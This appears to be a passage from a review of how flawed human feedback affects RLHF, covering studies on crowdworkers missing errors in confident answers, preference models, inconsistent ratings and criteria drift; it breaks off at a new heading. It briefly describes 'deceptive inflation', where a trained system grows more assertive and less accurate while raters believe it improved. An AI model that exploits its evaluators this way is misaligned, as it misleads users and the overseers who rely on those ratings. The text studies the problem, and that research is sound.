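The same arithmetic applies when the teacher can see everything but can't tell whether it is correct. The hidden fact is then whether a claim is true, and the teacher's belief about it depends on clues in the text, such as a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much a confident tone influences readers.

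The researchers used language models of the time, with 6 to 52 billion parameters, to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. Further instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers, people recruited online for short paid tasks, checked 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error, and other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

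| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, and they found the fewest in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. This bias does not cancel out when a teacher compares two answers, because it favours the more assertive one.

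Suppose an answer scores 1 if it has no factual errors and 0 if it has any. On average, the crowdworkers would score assertive answers 0.98 and cautious ones 0.93, while the researchers would score assertive answers 0.75 and cautious ones 0.88. A system trained only on the crowdworkers' judgements would become more assertive and less accurate, while its teachers thought it had improved. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation, even though the teachers could read every word of the answers.

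The exact figures should be read with some caution. The study's "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing and describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples were split among five styles of answer, about 60 each, so the rise the researchers found, from 20.3% to 24.6%, amounts to two or three answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. However, the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on assertive answers is too large to be explained by the small sample. The error rates are out of date, since they describe models from 2023.

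The crowdworkers may have lacked time more than knowledge. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they didn't need to know the answers already. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the request and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error.

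An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that people who rate overall quality pay even less attention to facts. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing the request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had much less effect.

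This could mean that the raters did not notice the errors or that they did not care about them, and only the first would be a mistake. There is some evidence for the first. People who had just checked the outputs for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so drawing attention to a fault does change the rating. (The checklist may also have suggested to them which faults ought to matter.)

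General impressions also affected the search for errors. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick opinion of an answer and then find faults to match. If so, it would be hard to fix the problem by asking teachers to score accuracy separately.

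Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. The study can't separate the effect of confident writing on readers from the tendency of better answers to sound more confident. Llama 2, the only model in the comparison that the researchers describe as trained with a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF makes systems more assertive, and "preliminary" is fair because the models differed in many other ways.

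### Whether experts judge better

If ordinary teachers miss errors because they lack the competence or the time, developers could hire better-qualified ones. The Hosking study can't show how much this would help, because its experts differed from its crowdworkers in time and motivation as well as knowledge. The three more recent studies below compare groups of judges on other tasks. They provide only indirect evidence, because none of them involved choosing between two AI outputs.

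*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had experts and crowdworkers assess how supportive people's replies were in conversations about personal troubles. In 48% of the conversations with a reply that the median expert considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The judges could read the whole exchange, and there were no facts to look up. The researchers suggest that the crowdworkers missed nuances or paid too little attention to context.

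The 48% probably overstates the difference between a typical expert and a typical crowdworker, since one dissenting crowdworker was enough for a case to count toward it. It is also less clear that the experts were right than it is with factual errors. If the aim is to comfort ordinary people, an ordinary reader who finds a reply comforting is arguably a good judge of it. But the experts' agreement shows that they applied a shared standard, and a developer who wanted a system to learn that standard would get a distorted version of it from the crowdworkers.

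Crowdworkers also did worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published papers. The researchers recruited 165 Americans online and gave each of them 20 texts from one task. The crowdworkers agreed with the human coders less than language models did. Ambiguous texts can't fully explain this, because the crowdworkers' agreement with the coders was low even on the more reliable tasks, where the language models and coders agreed more. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it shows only that the crowdworkers judged the texts differently from the coders.

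It is hard to find people with the right expertise just by asking for it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who did not were right 69.0% of the time, so filtering by that answer would not have improved accuracy. Local students with a background in the subject reached 80.8%, even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers' first. The researchers think the recruitment site did not make clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics.

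The students' advantage may have come from training, closer contact with the researchers or greater care, and the study doesn't separate these. The cause matters for RLHF because careless teachers need better pay or more time, while those who lack knowledge need training or replacement. Neither remedy fully solves the problem when the work is hard enough, since even the specialists in the *DeepFact* study often misjudged claims in their own fields.

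## The view that teachers misjudge the learner and the question they are asked

A teacher can assess everything in a clip correctly and still give misleading feedback, because the clip ends before the consequences of what it shows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. A teacher who counts only what happens on screen should prefer the speeding car, since it has suffered no damage. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the escape, because they can tell what is about to happen. The learner has to infer whether the teacher judged only what the clip showed or also what would follow, and the teacher may not know that this difference matters.

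### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Most preference learning uses the partial-return model, in which the teacher adds up the rewards within the clip:

partial return = Σ r(s, u)

The sum runs over the steps of the clip. At each step, s is the situation, u is the action the system takes, and r(s, u) is what that step is worth by the teacher's own aims. Knox and colleagues propose the regret model instead, in which the teacher judges how far each action falls short of the best one available:

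regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, u)]

V\*(s) is the most the system can still expect to earn from situation s if it acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, u) is the most it can still expect if it takes action u first. A clip with no mistakes has zero regret. Either score can go into the standard choice formula, with a minus sign in front of regret because less is better. If every action has a certain result, the values in the middle of the clip cancel out:

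regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

The two models can rank the same clips in opposite orders, as in this variation on an example from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). A delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. It starts four moves from the goal, so its highest possible score is 46.

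| Clip | Partial return | Most it can still earn afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −2 | 48 | 0 |
| Two moves away, picking up a coin | −1 | 44 | 3 |

When β is 1, a teacher who adds up rewards picks the coin clip 73% of the time, while a teacher who judges decisions picks the other clip 95% of the time.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game like this one, including what everything in it was worth, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the answers modestly better, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. The game may have put the regret model at a disadvantage,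 since the researchers designed it so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find.

The models also differ in how luck affects the teacher's preferences. A teacher who adds up rewards prefers a clip of someone winning the lottery to a clip of someone who never bought a ticket, while a teacher who judges decisions prefers the person who kept their money. This gives the regret model an advantage in theory. As the earlier example showed, an infallible teacher who looks only at outcomes can't convey whether a robot should gamble on a better meal. An infallible teacher who judges decisions can convey that the gamble is worth taking by preferring the attempt even when it fails.

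For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the distinction largely disappears because developers treat the whole answer as one step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when language models carry out longer tasks. A teacher who watches ten minutes of a coding agent's five-hour job is in much the same position as someone watching the van.

### Beliefs about what happens next

The regret model assumes that teachers recognise the best action when they see it, so they need to understand how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A teacher who wrongly believes that the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer clips in which it goes left. If the learner knows that the edge is solid and assumes the teacher knows it too,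 it wrongly infers that the teacher values the left edge for its own sake, when the teacher only wanted the robot to reach the treasure.

Teachers can also be wrong about the learner. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge an action by what they think this particular system would do afterwards, which may be far from the best possible. Their belief-based model scores a clip as follows (leaving out the discount that makes later steps count for less):

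score = Σ [Q_belief(s, u) − V_belief(s)]

Q_belief(s, u) is the value the teacher expects if the system takes action u and then carries on as the teacher imagines it would. V_belief(s) is the value the teacher expects if the imagined system also chooses the action at this step. When the teacher imagines a perfect system, the score is the negative of regret.

It isn't obvious where the teacher should get this belief. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that people can learn from the clips how the current policy behaves, and extrapolate. Dandekar and colleagues consider the system as it will be after training, which no teacher has seen.

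### When the cliff road is worth taking

In Dandekar and colleagues' main illustration, one clip shows a car reaching its destination by a road along the edge of a cliff, and the other shows it taking a longer road well away from the edge. The cliff road is quicker and nothing goes wrong in the clip, so a teacher who imagines a perfect driver should prefer it. But if the trained car can't copy the drive exactly, or drives less well afterwards, it may go over the edge.

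They work through a simpler version in which the safe action earns 0 and the risky one leads to a second choice, where the system either wins or loses. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the system makes the losing choice with probability p, the risky action is worth:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

The safe action is therefore better when the system loses more than half the time. A teacher who thinks it loses 30% of the time will recommend the risky action, expecting an average gain of 0.4. If it actually loses 70% of the time, it will lose an average of 0.4 by following that advice. A teacher who makes the opposite mistake recommends the safe action, and the system misses an average gain of 0.4.

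Misjudging the car matters more on a cliff road, because a fall is much worse than a slower trip. Suppose the time saved by taking the cliff road has a value of 1 and a fall has a value of −99. The road is then worth taking only if the car falls on less than 1% of drives. A teacher who believes the car falls once in 500 drives values the road at 0.8, but if it falls once in 50, the true value is −1. Few people could tell those two rates apart from a handful of clips.

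Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a teacher's mistaken beliefs can harm the trained system. They compare the teacher's belief with an ideal belief, one that would lead to the best system obtainable from the available comparisons. If the teacher's value for one action differs from the ideal value by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ, a number below 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for the worst case, in which the system keeps returning to the misjudged situation. With γ at 0.99, a misjudgement of 1 could lead to a loss of up to 100. If the teacher misjudges several actions, the largest error sets the limit. A tighter version of the bound weights each error by how often the system reaches the situation where it occurs.

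The proof covers one-step clips, error-free choices and a system that can learn each situation separately. In a neural network, a wrong lesson about one situation can spread to others, and the bound doesn't cover that. A developer also can't use the bound to measure how good a given set of teachers is, because nobody knows the ideal belief.

### A clumsy learner on a grid

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea without people by simulating a system crossing a seven-by-seven grid with one goal and two cliff cells. They made the system clumsy by having it sometimes act at random, and varied how clumsy the simulated teacher believed it to be. The table shows the average return after training.

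| Teacher's belief about random actions | Actually 0% | Actually 10% | Actually 30% | Actually 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the system that acted at random 10% of the time, which did better with a teacher who thought it was perfect. Among wrong beliefs, those closer to the truth were not always better. For a perfect system, a teacher who expected 50% random actions did less harm than one who expected 30%.

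The table also contradicts what the cliff story suggests. Doubting a perfect system led to a loss of at least 4.4, while believing that a very clumsy one was perfect led to a loss of only 0.4 or 1.1. Assuming perfection was therefore a fairly safe mistake on this grid, though a different layout or a higher cliff could easily change that. The experiment is better evidence for the general claim that beliefs about the learner matter than for any advice to expect less of the learner.

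### The crash video

Dandekar and colleagues then checked whether real people's answers depend on what they think of the learner. They recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake successfully. A second watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no introductory video.

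Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and waited behind it in the other. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people.

People who saw the crash gave more cautious answers than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will be more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

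This evidence has limits. The attention checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the replies of those who had seen the crash as less favourable about the car's safety. This suggests that the video changed their opinion of the car, though it doesn't rule out a change in their attitude to risk. The study didn't train a car on anyone's answers, so it can't show whose answers were more useful.

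### Teaching people to answer as the learner assumes

If teachers don't answer in the way the learner assumes, a developer can change the assumption or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach with the delivery game, after teaching all participants its scoring. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on screen while they compared clips. Others learned to calculate one of these scores themselves. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from the usual "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

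| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer fit to partial return | Closer fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Slight, not significant |

Showing the score is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate it would already know what the teacher wants. The other methods are practical, but the groups were very small. The significance tests also compare individual answers, and 50 answers from one person are likely to have a lot in common, so the results probably look firmer than they are.

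Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game, in which they guided a spaceship to Earth. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, and participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. Training in regret also had less room to help, because even untrained people's answers fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

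A different failure occurred in the original game. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, yet a learner trained on their answers did worse than one trained on the answers of people with no such training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put this down to what partial-return comparisons leave undetermined. Knox and colleagues had explained the problem with a task in which every step costs 1 until the system reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but the system now earns 1 per step and does best by never arriving. (The constant that was harmless in the earlier proof applied to whole behaviours, not to each step.)

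Rewording the question could also have the opposite of the intended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including by luck, but the wording moved answers significantly towards regret, a measure that ignores luck.

### Clearer answers or a different question

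Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their aims without changing the aims themselves. That is plausible in the delivery game, where the experimenters supplied the aims and everyone knew what a coin was worth. In most of the experiments, the learner also served those aims better when people's answers fit the preference model it used. Getting people to answer that way is ordinary communication, like agreeing on what "next Friday" means.

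It's harder to say the same when teachers bring their own aims. Someone worried about the car and the wall would not naturally ask which clip has the better immediate outcome, and the question tells them to leave that worry out. There is still a case for asking it, because a teacher who reports only what has happened so far keeps mistaken predictions, such as the belief about the edge of the treasure grid, out of the feedback, and the learner can work out the consequences itself. But it may be hard to judge half a computer program without thinking about the finished one. Asking about good decisions suits the way people already tend to judge, but it requires them to know what a good decision would be, and they may be using an AI system precisely because they don't. The better question is the one the teacher can answer, and the partial-return result shows that closely matching the learner's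 assumption doesn't guarantee this.

Teachers may also reinterpret the question unprompted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Someone who picks a clip of a car driving cautiously may therefore mean "I liked this better" or "I want the car to learn this", and the label doesn't show which.

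Correcting a teacher's belief about the learner raises fewer doubts than changing the question, because the belief can be true or false. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling teachers about the system's known limitations and showing them recent, representative examples of its behaviour. They consider it manipulative to select examples that hide the system's failures, because such videos could push people towards whatever answers the developer wanted. They have not yet tested whether honest examples lead to a better system when people supply all the labels. Even the most recent examples would not show how the system behaves after it learns from the teacher's next answers.

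## The view that teachers have no settled criterion to pass on

Outside experiments such as the delivery game, teachers have to bring their own aims, and they may have none that bear on the question. In PRISM, a collection of ratings from people's conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this person had any preference to express.

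This differs from being unable to see a behaviour, assess it or put a number on it, because in those cases the teacher still has a criterion, meaning a standard for judging an output good or bad. A better view or a fact-checker would not have helped anyone grade that greeting.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question, to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues the answers were only weakly correlated, and many people seemed to reply almost at random. People may give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

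*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that projects mostly did not let people comparing two outputs say that neither was good.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options, and instead construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations then seem relevant. For example, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". They do care about survival, so their answers carry some information, but the wording of the question also affects those answers.

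### One person, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that a person can rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on how the experimenter asks. They paired safe bets with long shots of about equal expected value.

| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 33% |
| Amount won | $4 | $16 |
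| Amount lost otherwise | $1 | $2 |
| Expected value | $3.95 | $3.94 |
| Selling price, if typical | $3.88 | $7.50 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. On average, they priced safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and long shots $3.56 above theirs. The prices in the last row are based on these averages.

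The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. The observed answers would require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where both kinds of reversal would be equally common. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. They also reported fairly strong preferences even in the cases where they later reversed, which suggests they weren't indifferent.

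Preferences probably reverse because people attend to different things when they price bets and when they choose between them. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and doesn't adjust it down enough, whereas someone choosing compares the bets feature by feature. In a second experiment, the size of the possible loss affected only choices, and the size of the possible win affected only prices. Reversals were less common in that experiment because the students named buying prices, which were lower. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

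A learner that saw only the choices would conclude that opinion was evenly split, while one that saw only the prices would conclude that nearly everyone preferred the long shot. More data would make each of them more confident. RLHF normally avoids the contradiction by asking in one way only, but then the developer's choice of format helps to determine the answer. (The experiment doesn't show that star ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers would conflict. Earlier work by the same researchers found that ratings of how attractive a bet is tend to go with choices rather than prices.)

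### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotation responses into four kinds and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM. In each case, one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message.

| Kind of response | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to express | A standard greeting | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
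| Constructed preference: depends on what is salient | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: a misread reply or task | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference, here not yet firm | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 | 1 |

They propose four tests for telling these apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking about the same value through several different items. Someone with a genuine preference should give much the same answer each time. But the tests can't detect a teacher who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative", because that teacher's answers are consistent.

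The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for inconsistency. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that rule. They also did not match the rest of the conversation, so a polite formula may have suited one exchange better than another.

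The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of all similar pairs. The overall rate is less clear because the paper gives it as 20% in one table and about 55% in another.

### Harm ratings and the wording of requests

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. On those three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical words.

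That is hard to defend as a considered judgement, but the two requests may not be quite equivalent. Only the first mentions rapidly increasing reactivity, and the average rater also thought it worse, by 15 points. A single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent. In the clearest of the three pairs, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. This result fits with what Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept, that many judgements are clear-cut and people probably have stable preferences about them.

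### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

To measure inconsistency across the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. They then calculated, for each person and each theme with at least five requests:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of the same number of their ratings picked at random

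A value near 1 means a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings. Most people scored below 1, so their ratings followed the themes at least somewhat.

The paper's headline result is that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but its detailed results support smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap in average ratings between the more consistent half of the raters, who rated harm higher, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the other half. Together, these make 28 requests,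 or 18.7%, which may be the source of the 18.6% figure.

More seriously, the measure can count careful judgement as inconsistency. Suppose five requests about privacy range from innocent to dangerous. One person rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another gives all five a 60. The second person looks more consistent but may just be reacting to the topic. Li and colleagues wrote requests at every level of harm, and the average human ratings broadly followed the intended levels (a correlation of 0.59), so much of the variation in ratings within a theme should reflect real differences in harm.

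The same flaw might help explain why consistent raters seemed stricter. Someone who rates every request on a dangerous theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary, while a more lenient person can spread the same requests over half the scale. In that case, removing "inconsistent" raters would partly mean removing lenient ones.

There is also some evidence that the ratings reflect lasting differences between people. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted a person's harm ratings better when adapted to that person, which would be impossible if everyone answered at random. But this doesn't prove that people have settled values, because a habit of using high or low numbers would also make someone easier to predict.

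### A preference that holds 75% of the time

Some critics of the non-attitude view reply that inconsistent choices indicate a weak preference. If someone chooses option a over option b in 75% of contexts, the standard choice formula with β = 2 gives option a an advantage of 0.55. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable.

But the paper's tests would have trouble detecting a weak preference. Asked the same question twice, someone who picks option a 75% of the time would contradict themselves 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time if the answers were independent, while someone with no preference would do so 50% of the time. The paper recommends repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person. Over 20 repeats, the person with the weak preference would average 7.5 contradictions and the person with none would average 10, but either number could easily differ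 by two or more through chance. The tests are much better at identifying strong preferences, since someone who picks option a 95% of the time would average only about two contradictions.

Filtering can also distort the preferences that remain. Suppose a developer asks everything twice and keeps only the answers that match. The person picks a both times in 56.25% of cases and b both times in 6.25%, so a's share of the remaining answers rises from 75% to 90%. The formula then puts a's advantage at 1.10, exactly twice the correct figure, because the filter has removed the inconsistent answers that help show how strong the preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information and suggest giving inconsistent answers less weight instead. It is still unknown whether either method produces a better reward model.

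They are right, however, that 75% can mean different things. Someone might always pick a when asked which answer is more helpful and b when asked which is safer. If three-quarters of the questions use the word "helpful" and the rest use "safer", this person picks a 75% of the time. The figure then depends on the developer's mix of questions, and a different mix could reverse the result.

### Criteria that change during grading

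Grading can also change what teachers are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. It then generates several possible checks for each criterion while the user grades outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

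The practitioners had all built software around language models. They were asked to check a model's outputs for 100 tweets. The model was supposed to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, leaving out hashtags. Most of the practitioners started from the suggested criteria, deleting some and adding one or two of their own. As they graded, they changed the list of criteria and the meaning of criteria already on it, and some went back to change earlier grades. Two people graded a few outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them said that grading had revealed rules that were not in the original instructions. Another participant, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

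Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. For example, few people would think to ask whether a hashtag that names a famous company should count as an entity until they saw one in an output, so a rubric completed before grading would not answer that question.

A study of nine people can show that criteria drift happens, but not how often, and it can't support a conclusion as strong as "impossible". The participants had answered a Twitter post seeking people interested in this problem. They had at most 40 minutes, and most used a task supplied by the researchers, so their views may have been less settled than their views about their own products. Three also found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving a single grade, and some of the changed grades may only have corrected mistakes. The study did not test whether the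 later criteria were better, and participants' ratings of how well the final checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7.

### Teachers who are still learning what they want

If grading is how people find out what they want, changing their minds is a sign of progress. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a simple version of this situation. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

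1. The person asks for an option, based on the rewards they have experienced so far.
2. The robot, which has seen the requests but never the rewards, decides which option the person actually gets.
3. The person experiences the reward and learns from it.

Suppose someone knows that tea satisfies them half the time and has never tried coffee, which would satisfy them 70% of the time. Their first coffee is bad, so they now think coffee is worthless and ask for tea. A robot that assumes they know their own taste keeps serving tea. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of robot can get stuck on the worse option permanently.

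A better robot serves coffee occasionally, and less often over time, so that the person's opinion of coffee approaches the truth. If the person asks most often for the drink that has been best on average so far, the robot eventually learns to serve the right one without tasting either. In a variant where the robot could act or let the person choose, the trained robots first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally kept to the option the person seemed to prefer.

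The researchers simulated people choosing among four options over 50 rounds, with each option giving a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how the person learns | Robot assumes the person already knows what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
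| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives uncertain options the benefit of the doubt | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored their learning was worse for most of these people than no robot. Standard RLHF similarly ignores learning when it pools a teacher's early and late comparisons as if they came from the same fixed criterion.

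The person who switches after every failure does badly alone but gains the most from help. The robot can infer from each request whether the last option succeeded, so it has as much information as if it saw the rewards. A consistency test would probably classify this person as having no preference, because they keep giving different answers to the same question. In the simulations, the robots did best with people whose early choices carried the most information about the best option (the correlation with lost reward was −0.82), and some of those people chose poorly on their own.

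These results come from simulated people who follow simple rules. The robot also needs a reasonable idea of which rule the person follows, and it can do harm if it assumes the wrong one. When it mistook someone who usually takes the best option so far for someone who is optimistic about uncertain options, its help left them 2.20 worse off.

### When judging changes the aim

In the bandit, each option's average reward stays fixed while the person learns about it, so it is clear what they want. Their later requests are better evidence of this than their early ones, and a developer who believed that teachers were like this would have them regrade the early outputs. Shankar and colleagues suspect that some criteria instead depend on which outputs a person happens to see. Researchers could test which is true by giving two groups the same outputs in different orders. If both groups ended with the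 same criteria, grading would have helped them discover what they wanted, but if their criteria stayed different, the order would have helped to create them.

Asking people to resolve their own contradictions gives mixed results. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, 14 students played for real money after careful instruction, and the experimenter then interviewed 11 who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them. At the prices in the earlier example, a student would buy the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safe bet they said they preferred, and sell that back for $3.88, losing $3.62 each time. The other two students refused to change any answer and insisted that all their answers reflected their true feelings.

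The nine who changed may have found out what they really preferred, or they may have given in to the interviewer's increasingly directive comments. For the two who refused, "what they intend" has no single meaning when the learner has to rank the bets. This also limits Lang and colleagues' theory of teachers with partial views, because if a teacher's aims change with the question, there is no single true return to overestimate or underestimate.

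A developer can still decide which answers to act on, such as the ones people stand by after seeing many examples, but this means choosing whose version of the aim counts, and a developer can easily do that without noticing. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extended the assistive bandit to people who avoid risk, and treated their caution as a bias for the robot to eliminate. Someone who picks the safe bet may have misjudged the odds or may simply dislike losing, and a robot that overrules them helps only if they misjudged the odds.

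## Whether training exploits the teacher's mistakes

A teacher's mistakes do more harm when the trained system often produces the kind of output the teacher misjudges. Training can make such outputs more common, as in the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe. Researchers disagree about the best-known attempt to measure how much this happens with real judges.

### Judging answers against the clock

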